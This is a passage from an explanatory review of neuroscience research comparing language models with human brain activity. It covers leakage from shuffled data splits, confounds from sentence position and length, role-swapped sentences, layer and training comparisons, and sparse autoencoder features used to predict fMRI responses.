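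More surprisingly, Schrimpf and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL with random weights still reached about 51% of the ceiling on average. A random vector for each word, with as many dimensions as GPT-2 XL but none of its architecture, stayed below 15%, so the number of features could not explain the score. They suggested that the transformer architecture might resemble something in the brain. In a later paper, a group that included Schrimpf proposed that the brain's language system might work like an untrained encoder whose output feeds into a trainable system.

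### How shuffled data leak information

A test of an encoding model is only as good as the separation between its training and test data. Schrimpf and colleagues shuffled the sentences before dividing them, so the first and third sentences of a passage could be in the training set and the second in the test set. Researchers in this field usually use a contiguous split, which puts each whole passage in either the training set or the test set.

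A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose one voxel responds to three passages as follows.

| Passage | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Responses within a passage are similar. The topic may be one reason, but the reader may also have been more alert during passage A than during passage B. A researcher fits a regression on the first and third sentences of each passage and tests it on the second. The "model" is only a label for each passage, so the regression predicts each passage's average training response, which is 4 for A, 1.5 for B and 3 for C. The actual responses are 5, 1 and 2. The correlation between predicted and actual responses is 0.92, even though the model contains no information about the words in the sentences.

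If the researcher instead holds out all of passage A, the regression has no training data for that label. It can only predict the same default value for all three sentences, so the label does not help predict brain activity.

A language model can act as such a label. Researchers feed it each sentence along with the earlier sentences of the passage, so sentences from one passage tend to produce similar activity in the model. A layer of GPT-2 XL has 1,600 units, while the larger of the two passage experiments had only 384 sentences. An unrestricted regression on those units has more weights than sentences, so it can fit its training data exactly and use whatever distinguishes one passage from another.

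To find out how much this mattered, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain*, built a baseline with no linguistic content. It gives each sentence its own unit, then blurs the activity across neighbouring sentences in the same passage, so neighbours look alike and different passages have nothing in common. The same group extended the analysis in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Communications* and first posted as *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. They report that with shuffled splits, the baseline did about as well as GPT-2 XL or better on all three sets of recordings. The baseline accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in the passage data, over 50% in the sentence data and nearly all of it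 in the story data.

The baseline probably captures some of the brain's response to language as well as contamination, because sentences in a passage share a topic. Hadidi and colleagues say that these data cannot separate the two. But when a passage label predicts brain activity as well as GPT-2 XL does, GPT-2 XL's score is not evidence of anything more sophisticated in the model. With contiguous splits, the baseline scored zero, as its design guarantees, while GPT-2 XL scored lower than before but still clearly above zero.

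Shuffling raised some scores more than others, so it could also distort comparisons between models. In the passage data, the early and late layers of GPT-2 XL scored best on shuffled splits, while the middle layers scored best on contiguous ones. A researcher who used shuffled splits to find the most brain-like layer would have picked one of the least brain-like layers as measured on contiguous splits. Across the model's 48 layers, the correlation between the two sets of scores was between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on how Hadidi and colleagues combined the activity for the words of a sentence.

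The comparison between models also changed when Hadidi and colleagues used contiguous splits. They tested 45 models, including 36 of the original 43, and reused the original measurements of next-word prediction. Models that predicted the next word better had higher brain scores only when the comparison included static word embeddings, which do badly on both measures. Among models that use context, the correlation was not significant in any of the three datasets. Transformers that process text only from left to right, such as GPT-2, also no longer consistently scored higher than other kinds of language model.

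Part of that lead also came from how Schrimpf and colleagues got one vector per sentence. They took the model's activity at the last token, which in the passage data is always a full stop. Using that method, Hadidi and colleagues found that left-to-right transformers significantly outscored transformers that read in both directions in 51% of pairwise comparisons, even with contiguous splits. When they instead averaged or summed the activity over all the words, the figure fell below 10%.

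Schrimpf and colleagues have corrected a different mistake, in which the models received sentences from other passages on the same topic as context. They show in their code repository, *neural nlp*, that the correction barely changes the scores. The correction does not address the shuffling.

Most of the field did not make this error. Hadidi and colleagues identified eight studies that used shuffled splits, only one of which clearly reported this. Seven of the eight used the same three datasets. Of 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings, one used shuffled splits.

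### What position, length and single words explain

Contiguous splits stop the leak, but they do not show what the remaining prediction depends on. To find out, Feghhi and colleagues started with simple features and added more complex ones step by step. For the passage data, the first features were a sentence's position in its passage (first, second, third or fourth) and its length in words. They then added static word embeddings, as well as vectors for the different senses of a word ("mouse" as an animal or a device) and a representation of sentence structure.

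They measured how much of GPT-2 XL's success each set of features could account for. In simplified form, the share is

Ω = 1 − (R² of both together − R² of the simple features) ÷ R² of GPT-2 XL,

where R² is the share of variance explained in held-out recordings. Suppose GPT-2 XL alone explains 4% of the variance, the simple features explain 3%, and the two together explain 3.6%. GPT-2 XL then adds 0.6 points to the simple features, which is 15% of its own 4%, so the simple features account for the other 85%.

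| Features | Share of GPT-2 XL's prediction, 384-sentence experiment | Share, 243-sentence experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Position and length | 39% | 61% |
| Adding static word meanings | 81% | 90% |
| Adding word senses | 86% | 92.5% |
| Adding sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

In the smaller experiment, position, length and static word meanings predicted brain activity slightly better than GPT-2 XL did (R² of 0.040 against 0.037). The static vectors in the table include a little contextual processing, because Feghhi and colleagues replaced each pronoun with the noun it stood for. The shares were nearly the same when they kept the pronouns and used GloVe, an older set of word vectors.

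Hadidi and colleagues found much the same with somewhat different methods. In the passage data, position, word rate (the number of words in each sentence or stretch of speech) and GloVe accounted for over 85% of GPT-2 XL's prediction. Position alone accounted for over 80% in the sentence data. Position and word rate accounted for nearly all of it in the story data, but GPT-2 XL explained so little there that the percentage is unstable. Adding GPT-2 XL to the simple features significantly improved prediction in about 3.4% of voxels and 4.7% of electrodes, and in none of the 60 regions in the story data. Three other language models gave similar results.

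Position and word rate accounted for more than 98% of the brain activity that the untrained version of GPT-2 XL explained in every dataset. Adding the network to these two features did not improve prediction in any voxel, electrode or region.

Feghhi and colleagues also explained how a network with random weights can carry information about sentence position and length. GPT-2 XL adds a vector to each token that depends on the token's position in the input. With random weights these vectors are arbitrary, but a given position always gets the same one, so sentences at similar points in a passage produce similar activity. Length enters through the network's activation function, which turns inputs that average zero into outputs that average slightly more than zero, so their total grows with the number of words. If each word contributes 0.1, a ten-word sentence gives 1 and a twenty-word sentence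 gives 2. The random word vectors in the 2021 control had no such positional signal, which may be why they scored so much lower. The architecture therefore matters mainly because it encodes word position and the number of words.

A simple feature can still correlate with something interesting in the brain. In the sentence data, activity at many electrodes rises from the first word to the eighth, and the researchers who recorded it interpreted the rise as the brain constructing the sentence's meaning. A counter from one to eight predicts such a rise well without constructing any meaning. Passages may also introduce a topic in the first sentence and elaborate on it later. Hadidi and colleagues leave open whether the brain responds to position itself or to content that varies with position. Given their result, we cannot tell from these recordings which of the two GPT-2 XL has captured.

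The analysis may also understate what language models add. Regressions on thousands of noisy features overfit more easily than regressions on five, so small datasets put large models at a disadvantage. The stimuli were also short and rather artificial. *Open reviews* (2025), a neuroscientist's collection of published peer reviews, raises the possibility that the localizer selects the wrong voxels for this purpose. The localizer picks voxels that respond strongly to sentences of any kind, while an encoding model needs voxels whose response differs from one sentence to the next. Other studies have found many well-predicted voxels outside the areas this localizer selects.

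### The four gates of L-PACT

The three datasets behind the 2021 result are small and unusual, so results from other recordings are informative. *Do Language Models Align with Brains* (Jia, 2026) reanalyzes two sets of electrode recordings and one set from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that neural activity produces, using a procedure called L-PACT. Each row of the analysis is a combination such as one model, one brain region and one time window. A row must pass four gates to count as evidence of similarity in the full sense.

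| Gate | Requirement | Rows that look positive by a laxer rule | Rows that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The model's features predict held-out activity better than a simple baseline and better than the best of several control features | 196 of 414 beat the baseline | 0 |
| Relations | The model's pattern of similarity to many brain sites resembles a brain site's own pattern, more than any control's does | 1,224 of 2,304 show some resemblance | 0 |
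| Mechanism stripping | Removing one kind of information, such as how surprising each word is, harms prediction most where the brain should be using it | 2,710 of 4,320 show some harm | 0 |
| Reliability | The result reaches a set fraction of the agreement between brain recordings | 809 reach a quarter of it | 0 |

The final decision has the form

G = g₁ × g₂ × g₃ × g₄ × c × ρ,

where each g is 1 if the row passes that gate and 0 if it does not, c records whether the result survives the controls, and ρ whether it replicates across people or recording sessions. A single zero makes the product zero, however strong the rest of the evidence. The final table had 146 rows, and none passed even one of the four gates.

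A procedure that never produces a positive result would yield the same table, so Jia ran several positive controls. When Jia split the recordings in half, the halves agreed with each other. Simple regressions detected the brain's response to word onsets and, where sound files were available, to the loudness of speech. In the most informative control, Jia replaced the language model with brain activity from one session. In one of the electrode datasets, this activity passed a version of the relations gate on all nine summary measures. In the other, where the activity came from a different person's brain, it passed on none. An artificial signal that Jia planted in simulated data passed all four gates.

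These controls show that parts of the procedure can detect a real signal. But only the simulation passed all four gates, and neither the prediction test nor the stripping test was run with a brain in place of a model, so it is unclear whether a second human brain would have passed. If it would have failed, we can conclude little about language models in particular from their failure.

The prediction gate is especially strict. Jia compared each model with the best of up to eight kinds of control. If a model and eight controls were equally good and only noise separated them, the model would come first one time in nine. Some controls also contain a lot of linguistic information. One is the model's own activity with the context cleared at the start of every sentence, which still reflects what each sentence means. A model that fails to beat this control may still resemble the brain in how it represents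 single sentences. Jia acknowledges that the controls can mask genuine similarity, but reports that no row passed overall even when any one family of controls was left out.

Jia's raw scores are another reason for doubt, because only 35 of the 414 prediction rows had a positive correlation with brain activity. Of the 196 rows that beat the simple baseline, at least 161 did so without a positive correlation. In most rows, then, the model's features did not predict brain activity, so there was no successful prediction for the controls to explain away. Other researchers do find positive correlations using electrode recordings. *Aligning brains into a shared space improves their alignment* reports an average of 0.188, which rose to 0.257 after different people's recordings were mapped onto common dimensions. Jia used existing processed files and stored model features, which may have lost some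 information.

The 146 rows also cover less than they appear to. The MEG dataset supplied 134 of them, and only one of its recording sessions was usable for the relations test. All six models were small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. A row could pass the stripping gate only if it had passed the prediction gate, so the third zero in the table follows from the first. L-PACT is a useful specification of what a strong claim would need, but its result of 0 of 146 is much weaker evidence that language models do not resemble brains than it seems.

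### Evidence that some similarity is real

Two studies listed in *Open reviews*, one with many more people and one with more data per person, found that better next-word predictors had higher brain scores, which is one of the disputed results. The first studied about 100 people with fMRI and 95 with MEG, and in the second each participant listened to five hours of stories. The reviewer's spot check suggests that such studies generally used contiguous splits. Hadidi and colleagues describe the wider literature as mixed but leaning positive, and say that their own failure to find the correlation applies only to the three datasets they analysed.

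Even a solid correlation would not show that the brain predicts words. Antonello and Huth argue this in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery* (2024) and offer another explanation for why language models fit brain data. Training on next-word prediction may produce features that are useful for language in general, and the brain may share those features without sharing the training objective. For example, to continue "The keys to the cabinet", a network has to represent that "keys" is plural and that the cabinet is not the subject. A listener needs the same information to understand the sentence, whether or not the brain predicts the next word.

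In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2026) tested whether earlier correlations between language models and fMRI responses have a trivial explanation. The correlations remained after Parra reduced the number of dimensions and changed the similarity measure, so they were not an artefact of comparing very long vectors. They were also specific to models trained on human language. This counts against the explanation that the correlations reflect only position in the text, provided the models trained on other material also tracked position.

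Parra also found that the correlations depend on positional encoding, the part of a model that tracks word order. The positional confound would explain this, but a model without positional encoding also loses information it needs to understand sentences, so the finding fits either explanation. Specificity to human language is similarly limited as evidence, because GloVe vectors also come from human language and predict brain activity fairly well without any understanding of sentences. Parra's specificity result therefore counts against the idea that any network would produce these correlations, but it does not show that the similarity goes beyond the meanings of individual words.

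The most demanding test of generalisation is a November 2026 study in *Nature Neuroscience*, which Veerakone (2026) describes for MIT in *Many languages, one common neural code*. Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and their colleagues used multilingual language models to predict the brain activity of speakers of 21 languages. These models represent text from many languages in a common set of dimensions. The researchers combined new fMRI recordings with existing ones, which covered 12 languages from four families.

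The researchers first fitted a regression to predict brain activity from the model's activity in one language. They then gave the model material in a second language and used the same regression weights, without refitting them, to predict brain activity in people listening to or reading that language. According to *Open reviews*, which assessed the preprint, the predictions were accurate across several languages.

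The leak that undermined the 2021 scores cannot explain this transfer, because the training and test data come from different recordings of different material, so no test sentence is next to a training sentence. Word forms cannot explain it either, since most of the languages share few words. The team attributes the transfer to meaning in its preprint, *Multilingual Computational Models Capture a Shared Meaning Component in Brain Responses*.

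Position and word rate could still explain the transfer between languages. A brain response that rises at the start of a story, or whenever speech speeds up, could do so in every language, and an encoding model that had learned it in one language would predict it in another. Ruling this out requires the same comparison with simple features that Feghhi and colleagues made. The study's main conclusion is also about people. It uses the model as a common scale to compare speakers of different languages, and finds that their brains respond to similar content in similar ways. This requires the model to represent meaning consistently across languages, but not to work like a brain.

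### What a well-controlled brain score establishes

A brain score is worth interpreting when researchers have tested it on whole passages or stories left out of the fitting, compared it with predictions from position, word rate and static word meanings, and run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the model. If the trained model still improves the prediction, its activity contains information about the text that the simpler features lack. This information varies with the brain's response and is in a form that a linear regression can use. If the result also holds for new people, topics or languages, the information is less likely to be peculiar to one set of materials.

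That is a claim about shared information. It is one of the weaker claims, much weaker than a claim about a shared mechanism, and it has no bearing on a model's goals. It can still be useful, because researchers can then ask which information the model and the brain share.

The explained variance is small, at least in the recordings that started the debate. In the 384-sentence experiment, Feghhi and colleagues chose the best combination of features for each voxel and found that position, length and static word meanings explained 2.9% of the variance in the brain's responses. Adding GPT-2 XL raised this to 3.6%. When the simpler features also included word senses and sentence structure, the figures were 3.5% without GPT-2 XL and 3.9% with it. GPT-2 XL therefore explained about a third of a percentage point of the variance that none of the simpler features could.

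## Equal scores with different organisation: who did what to whom

"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words but describe different events. A model that registered only which words a sentence contains could not tell them apart. It might still predict brain activity fairly well, because in ordinary stories different meanings usually come with different words. So even a well-controlled brain score does not show whether the brain and the model organise their shared information in the same way. To find out, researchers need sentences or a scoring method that would produce different results for differently organised systems.

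### Sentences built from the same words

*Human brains track who did what to whom in ways AI language models don't* (Dolan, 2026) describes a 2015 imaging study in which neighbouring parts of the left temporal cortex separately tracked who performed an action and who it was done to. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, wrote six sets of 18 sentences to test whether language models organise sentences in a similar way. Each set started from one event, such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants added an adjective, a time or a place, and others replaced a noun or verb. The crucial variants swapped the roles, as in "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

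Thirty native English speakers read all 108 sentences in a high-resolution fMRI scanner, most of them four times. Fodor and colleagues had recruited 39 people but excluded seven who did badly on comprehension questions and two who moved too much. They then compared brains and models using representational similarity analysis, controlling for sentence length. The 108 sentences form 5,778 pairs. In 918 of these, both sentences come from the same set and so share most of their words.

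They compared four main ways of representing a sentence. The simplest averages static word vectors and ignores word order. The second uses transformers that turn a sentence into a single vector, and averages the results from five of them. A graph method represents each sentence as concepts linked by their relations. A hybrid method has GPT-4 label the parts of a sentence by role, such as agent (who acts) or patient (who is acted on), and compares two sentences role by role.

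Suppose the vectors for "dog" and "man" have a similarity of 0.4, and those for "man" and "woman" 0.7. Averaging gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same vector, so their similarity is 1, the maximum. The hybrid method adds 0.5 to the similarity of each matching role, then weights the verb by 3 and the agent and patient by 2 each. Two identical sentences therefore score 1.5. The swapped pair scores (3 × 1.5 + 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.9) ÷ 7, or about 1.16. "The dog bit the man" and "the dog bit the woman" score (3 × 1.5 + 2 × 1.5 + 2 × 1.2) ÷ 7, or about 1.41. The hybrid method thus scores the swapped pair as less similar than the pair that differs only in who was bitten, while averaging scores it as more similar.

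Over all 5,778 pairs, every method correlated positively with activity in the brain's language network, and the transformers did no better than averaged words. Most of those pairs differ in vocabulary, which every method can detect. The results differed for the 918 pairs from within a set. The table also shows how well each method matched the judgements of 502 other people, who rated online how similar the sentences were in meaning.

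| Method | Correlation with the language network, 918 pairs | Correlation with people's ratings, 918 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Hybrid | 0.070 | 0.698 |

A negative correlation means that the sentence pairs a model represents as more alike tend to be those the brain represents as less alike. The transformers' main error was that they represented swapped sentences as too similar. Fodor and colleagues had preregistered the prediction that the hybrid would do best, followed by the transformers and then averaged words.

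These results don't show that language models lack information about who did what to whom. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly to rate the similarity of the sentences, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than any of the four methods. The hybrid also relied on GPT-4 to identify the roles. Fodor and colleagues stress that a transformer can encode and use roles without giving them as much weight as the brain does in its overall representation of a sentence. Summarising each sentence as a single vector may also lose some of what the model represents about individual words.

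There are reasons to be cautious about the brain results too. People's ratings had a correlation of about zero with brain activity on the 918 pairs, so human judgements of meaning would have done poorly on this test as well. Fodor and colleagues suspect that the tasks were too different, since the raters compared sentences side by side and the people in the scanner read them one at a time. The appearance of the sentences may also have affected the results, because the graph method matched the visual cortex better than any other region on these pairs. A reviewer of *When word order matters* pointed out that the graph and hybrid methods matched other regions less well after controlling for visual activity, although the ranking of the four methods stayed the same.

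The results also depend on the similarity measure. Comparing the same graphs in a different way gave a much poorer match with the brain, so representing roles explicitly does not guarantee a good match. The safest conclusion is that the transformers' sentence vectors organise these sentences differently from the brain, which standard comparisons on varied text would not have revealed. The evidence that the brain organises sentences as the hybrid does is weaker, because a correlation of 0.07 leaves nearly all of the brain's pattern unexplained.

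### Matching one region but not its relations to others

Vision researchers have found a similar divergence without designing special stimuli. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling et al., 2026) compared a broad range of vision models with fMRI recordings of people watching videos. By the usual measures, many different models matched a given visual region about equally well, and the differences between their scores were within the variation between people.

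Höfling and colleagues then added a second requirement, which they call alignment pattern analysis. Each visual region resembles some other regions more than others, and this profile is very stable from person to person. If a model really resembles a region, it should have the same profile. Suppose a region's similarities to three other regions are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and two models each match the region itself at 0.6, so a benchmark that measured only this match would score them equally. One model's similarities to the same three regions are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which correlate perfectly with the brain's profile. The other model's are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, which correlate with it at −1.

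In the real data, models that had seemed equivalent differed sharply on this test, and even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce the profiles. Höfling and colleagues conclude that the usual scores may be enough for choosing a model to predict brain responses, but that claims about a shared computation need stronger evidence.

The scores may tie partly because good networks tend to resemble each other. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) discusses the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on large and varied data converge on the same representations. Mineault treats convergence as the default and asks where brains and networks diverge. If almost any well-trained network would match the brain to some degree, a match is weak evidence for any particular network's design.

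Finer comparisons can also reveal similarities that coarser ones miss. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) rotated the activity of 12 language models, which mixes the units together but preserves the distances between responses. Rotation weakened all 12 models' match with the brain's language network, in both experiments it used and with whole passages held out. The drop was modest, but it suggests that individual units contribute to the match, a contribution that comparing distances could not detect.

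In 2025, Jenelle Feather and colleagues proposed a general standard, the NeuroAI Turing test. It adds a requirement to Alan Turing's original test of behaviour: a model's internal representations must differ from a brain's by no more than one brain's differ from another's. This is sensible, since a model shouldn't be expected to resemble a person's brain more than other people's brains do. But how demanding the test is depends on the measure. By the noise ceiling of the 2021 study, which also reflected agreement between people, GPT-2 XL would nearly have met the internal requirement on the passage data, even though a passage label did about as well. The profiles that Höfling and colleagues used would make the test harder, because people agree closely on them and models do not.

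### Depth, surprise and compression

If a language model and a brain processed sentences in similar stages, the model's early layers should best match brain regions that handle sound, and its later layers should best match regions that handle meaning. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with fMRI recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* (49 in English, 35 in Mandarin and 28 in French). The researchers divided the brain into 416 regions and predicted each region's activity from the layers of several versions of BERT.

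The models predicted brain activity in largely the same regions for all three languages. But those regions hardly changed from one layer to the next, so there was little sign that a layer's depth in the model corresponded to a stage of processing in the brain. BERT's contextual representations explained some unique variance but did not consistently outperform static word vectors.

Yang and colleagues also tested two common explanations for why some layers match the brain better than others: prediction and compression. They measured prediction by surprisal, which is higher when the model assigns a word a lower probability, and compression by intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's activity varies. Neither measure rose and fell across the layers as the brain scores did. The researchers think the scores mostly reflect information about word meanings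 that persists from layer to layer, whatever the model is computing.

Other studies reach different conclusions about depth, perhaps partly because of how they recorded brain activity. Neuroscience News reports that Ariel Goldstein and colleagues used electrodes on the brain to measure activity while people listened to a thirty-minute recording. Early layers matched early brain responses, and deeper layers matched later ones. In the data that Yang and colleagues used, each brain image took two seconds, during which a listener hears several words, so the images could not have shown a sequence of steps within a single word. Yang and colleagues looked for the stages in different places, while Goldstein and colleagues looked for them at different times. A brain could go through the stages at different times without carrying them out in different places.

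The evidence on compression is also mixed. *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) found that intrinsic dimensionality correlated strongly with brain similarity across the layers of Llama-3.1, as long as the model received enough of the preceding conversation. But many properties of a network peak in its middle layers, and any two that do will correlate across layers whether or not one explains the other.

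### The match levels off while reasoning improves

Researchers can also track how the match with the brain's language network develops as a model learns. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) does this with Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The study covers eight sizes, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at 34 points over about 300 billion tokens, or pieces of text. At each point the researchers measured the match, holding out entire stories or topics, and gave the models two kinds of test. Tests of formal competence include choosing the grammatical sentence from a nearly identical pair. Tests of functional competence cover school science, common sense, and reasoning about people and physical objects.

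The match with the brain followed formal competence closely and functional competence much less. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that the match peaked between 2 and 8 billion tokens, within the first 3% of training, and then levelled off or declined. Scores on reasoning and world knowledge kept improving long afterwards. Larger models did not reliably match the brain better when the researchers used the same number of units from each model. Once models were better than people at predicting the next word, better prediction was not associated with a better match.

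AlKhamissi and colleagues infer that the language network mainly encodes the form of language, but there are other possible explanations. The match between models and the language network levels off early in training, but grammar is only one of several abilities that models acquire early. People in the scanner mostly read or heard straightforward sentences and stories, which may not have required the kind of reasoning that models learn late. Untrained models also scored about half as high as trained ones, so part of the match probably comes from simple features such as word position.

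The link with grammar doesn't necessarily contradict Fodor and colleagues' finding that transformers gave too little weight to grammatical roles, since a model can choose the right verb form every time and still represent two sentences as similar because they share words. The two groups do disagree about method. AlKhamissi and colleagues consider representational similarity analysis unsuitable for current language datasets, because it was worse than linear prediction at distinguishing real text from random tokens. Fodor and colleagues chose it partly because it can compare brain activity with a graph, which a linear encoding model can't easily do.

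*Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (Fang, 2025) used recordings from electrodes inside the brain to compare how models and people represent sentence structure. Gemma 2 was more similar to the brain than its predecessor Gemma, but Llama 3.1 was less similar than Llama 2. A model's abilities can evidently improve while its similarity to the brain either rises or falls.

### Shared principles or a shared mechanism?

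Researchers currently disagree about whether such results tell us how the brain works. In *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) argue for a deep connection between language models and brains. In their view, both represent every kind of linguistic structure, from sounds to meanings, as patterns of activity across many units, and both learn those patterns from language in context instead of applying explicit rules. In one study they cite, a speech-recognition network predicted brain activity during about 100 hours of natural conversation far better than phonemes and parts of speech did.

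Nastase and colleagues write that a good linear fit in an encoding model means the language model captures features that the brain also encodes, but does not by itself show a similar architecture or algorithm. They defend what they call a narrower claim, that the two systems have converged on a similar format. Their conclusion goes further, attributing the success of language models to "the same computational principles that govern biological brains" and describing the result as a "fully mechanistic model".

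Murphy (2026), in *No country for old linguists*, objects to this step. Murphy agrees that the brain does not divide language neatly into separate parts, and that similarity can help rule out some theories of how the brain works. But Murphy argues that similarity cannot identify the mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same similarity. Murphy also finds the caveat about algorithms hard to reconcile with the claims about shared principles and mechanistic models.

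Murphy's argument is stronger, though the phrase "fully mechanistic" is ambiguous. A language model is a mechanism, and researchers can inspect every step of it, but that does not make it the brain's mechanism. Nastase and colleagues themselves note that patterns across many units occur almost everywhere in the brain, including in vision and movement, so sharing this format with a language model is weak evidence about how the brain processes language in particular.

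The hybrid's success is a more specific challenge to Nastase and colleagues, who advise against looking for rule-based linguistic categories in brains or models. The hybrid sorts words into such categories, and it matched the brain best on the 918 pairs. They would probably reply that findings from isolated, artificial sentences often fail to generalise to everyday language, which is a fair criticism of a study with six basic events. But words and roles are so closely tied in everyday language that researchers can seldom tell which of them produced a match. Progress will probably require natural stories in which researchers also vary the roles.

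A similar disagreement has arisen over models trained on brain recordings. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in such models. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink are among those that released or began building them this year. In November, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether a model that predicts brain activity will also help to explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body. A model that accurately predicts how a patient's brain will respond to stimulation could be a valuable tool even if it works quite differently from the brain and so doesn't explain it.

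Researchers would have to intervene to find out whether the mechanisms match. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) suggests treating language models as systems to perturb, much as biologists treat laboratory animals. In *Linguistics and Human Brain*, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) also want behavioural, temporal, causal and biological evidence before anyone makes a mechanistic claim.

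### Why a match with language regions reveals little about goals

These studies firmly support the first step on the ladder of claims, that models and brains contain some of the same information about a text. They only partly support the second, that models and brains organise this information similarly. Sentences about different things are far apart in both systems, but sentences that differ in who did what to whom are much closer together in the transformers than in the brain. None of the main comparisons involved altering a brain or a model to test whether it used the shared information, and attempts to match stages of processing have given conflicting results. The evidence provides even less support for claims about goals.

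One reason is that the human language network does not seem to be where people plan or reason. It responds strongly to sentences but not to arithmetic, and AlKhamissi and colleagues cite studies of patients who lost much of their language to brain damage but could still do mathematics, solve problems and work out what other people were thinking. If people plan mostly with other brain regions, even a perfect match between a model and the language network would leave the model's planning untested.

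*A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (Finn, 2026) found that 1–3% of a model's dimensions, or 40 to 120 in a layer with 4,000, predicted brain activity as well as the full set did. These were not the directions in which the model's activity varied most. The model's computations in the remaining dimensions could therefore change completely without affecting its brain score.

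Language models also predict some activity outside the language network, including in areas associated with thinking about other minds. These experiments measure how people and models respond to a given text. For example, someone listening to a story about a robbery has to follow the robbers' plan, and so does a model that predicts the next sentence. If their activity matches, both have probably represented the plan, but the match is not evidence that either has the robbers' goals.

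## Sparse autoencoder features as predictors of brain responses

A good brain score shows that a model's activity carries information about the brain's response, but not what that information is. Single units in language models often respond to several unrelated things, so a regression's weights on thousands of units are hard to interpret. In 2026 several teams replaced the units with sparse autoencoder features, many of which people can describe in words. AI safety researchers use the same kind of feature to look for things like deception inside models, and a match with the brain might seem like independent evidence that the features are real.

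### Training a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders rest on the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has units. Each concept has its own direction, and only a few concepts are active at once. The autoencoder takes the activity x of one layer, turns it into a much longer list of feature activities z, and rebuilds the original from that list:

z = f(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Training sets the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c. In the simplest version, the function f replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the activity of one feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard quantity that training minimises, which for feature activities of zero or more is

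loss = the average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises feature activity, which pushes most features to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the most active features.

Suppose a layer has two units with activity 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has three features: "France" with direction (1, 0), "food" with direction (0, 1) and "French food" with direction (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activity perfectly from "France" at 3 and "food" at 4, for a penalty of 7λ, or from "French food" alone at 5, for a penalty of 5λ. The combined feature gives the lower loss even if the model handles France and food separately and never uses the combination, because the loss doesn't depend on what the model does with its activity.

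The labels come afterwards. A person or another language model looks at the texts that activate a feature most and writes a description.

### Predicting the brain from labelled features

In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) used high-resolution fMRI recordings of eight people hearing 200 varied sentences three times each. They ran the same sentences through Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and recorded the activity of its 2,304 dimensions at layer 12. They used an existing autoencoder to convert this activity into about 32,000 features, which they averaged over each sentence. For each voxel, they used one regression to select a few useful features and another to predict the response to held-out sentences from those features. The second regression always included surprisal, a common measure of how hard a sentence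 is to process.

The regressions selected 18 features per voxel on average and predicted the responses about as well as the raw activity did. Features from a second, more conventional autoencoder did somewhat worse.

An earlier analysis of these recordings found voxels that responded to how difficult a sentence was, and others that responded to how abstract or concrete it was. In the voxels that responded most to difficult sentences, surprisal alone predicted responses as well as surprisal plus model features. In the abstract and concrete voxels, adding the features made predictions much better. A feature for descriptions of places was associated with weaker responses in 156 of 160 abstract voxels, and a feature for emotions and relationships was associated with stronger responses in 144 of the 160.

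The language network shows a similar division. Adding model features to surprisal did not significantly improve prediction in the middle frontal gyrus, but clearly improved it in the temporal regions. In two other datasets, one of people reading and one of people listening to stories, the gain was again smallest in the middle frontal gyrus and largest in the anterior temporal region.

Despite this division, features chosen for one language voxel predicted voxels in other language regions almost as well as voxels in the same region (0.50 against 0.51). Kleinman and Goldstein (2026), in *Back to the Feature*, found more separation using electrodes on the brain. The predictive features differed between temporal and frontal sites, and between activity before and after a word began. fMRI may blur such differences because it is far slower than electrodes.

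Lepori and colleagues also examined voxels that responded reliably to sentences but that the earlier analysis could not explain. A cluster of 32 responded to people, and was predicted by features for emotions, pronouns and people taking action. The team then searched for the same profile elsewhere, without using anatomy. In the five participants who had more than three matching voxels, 143 of 178 fell in an area near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes that is associated with thinking about other minds, compared with 20 of 86 voxels that the same features predicted well but with a different profile. The team did not run a separate test to locate that area in these participants, so the link between these voxels and thinking about other minds is a specific hypothesis for the next experiment. It would have been hard to find using raw model activity.

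### The prediction comes from general features

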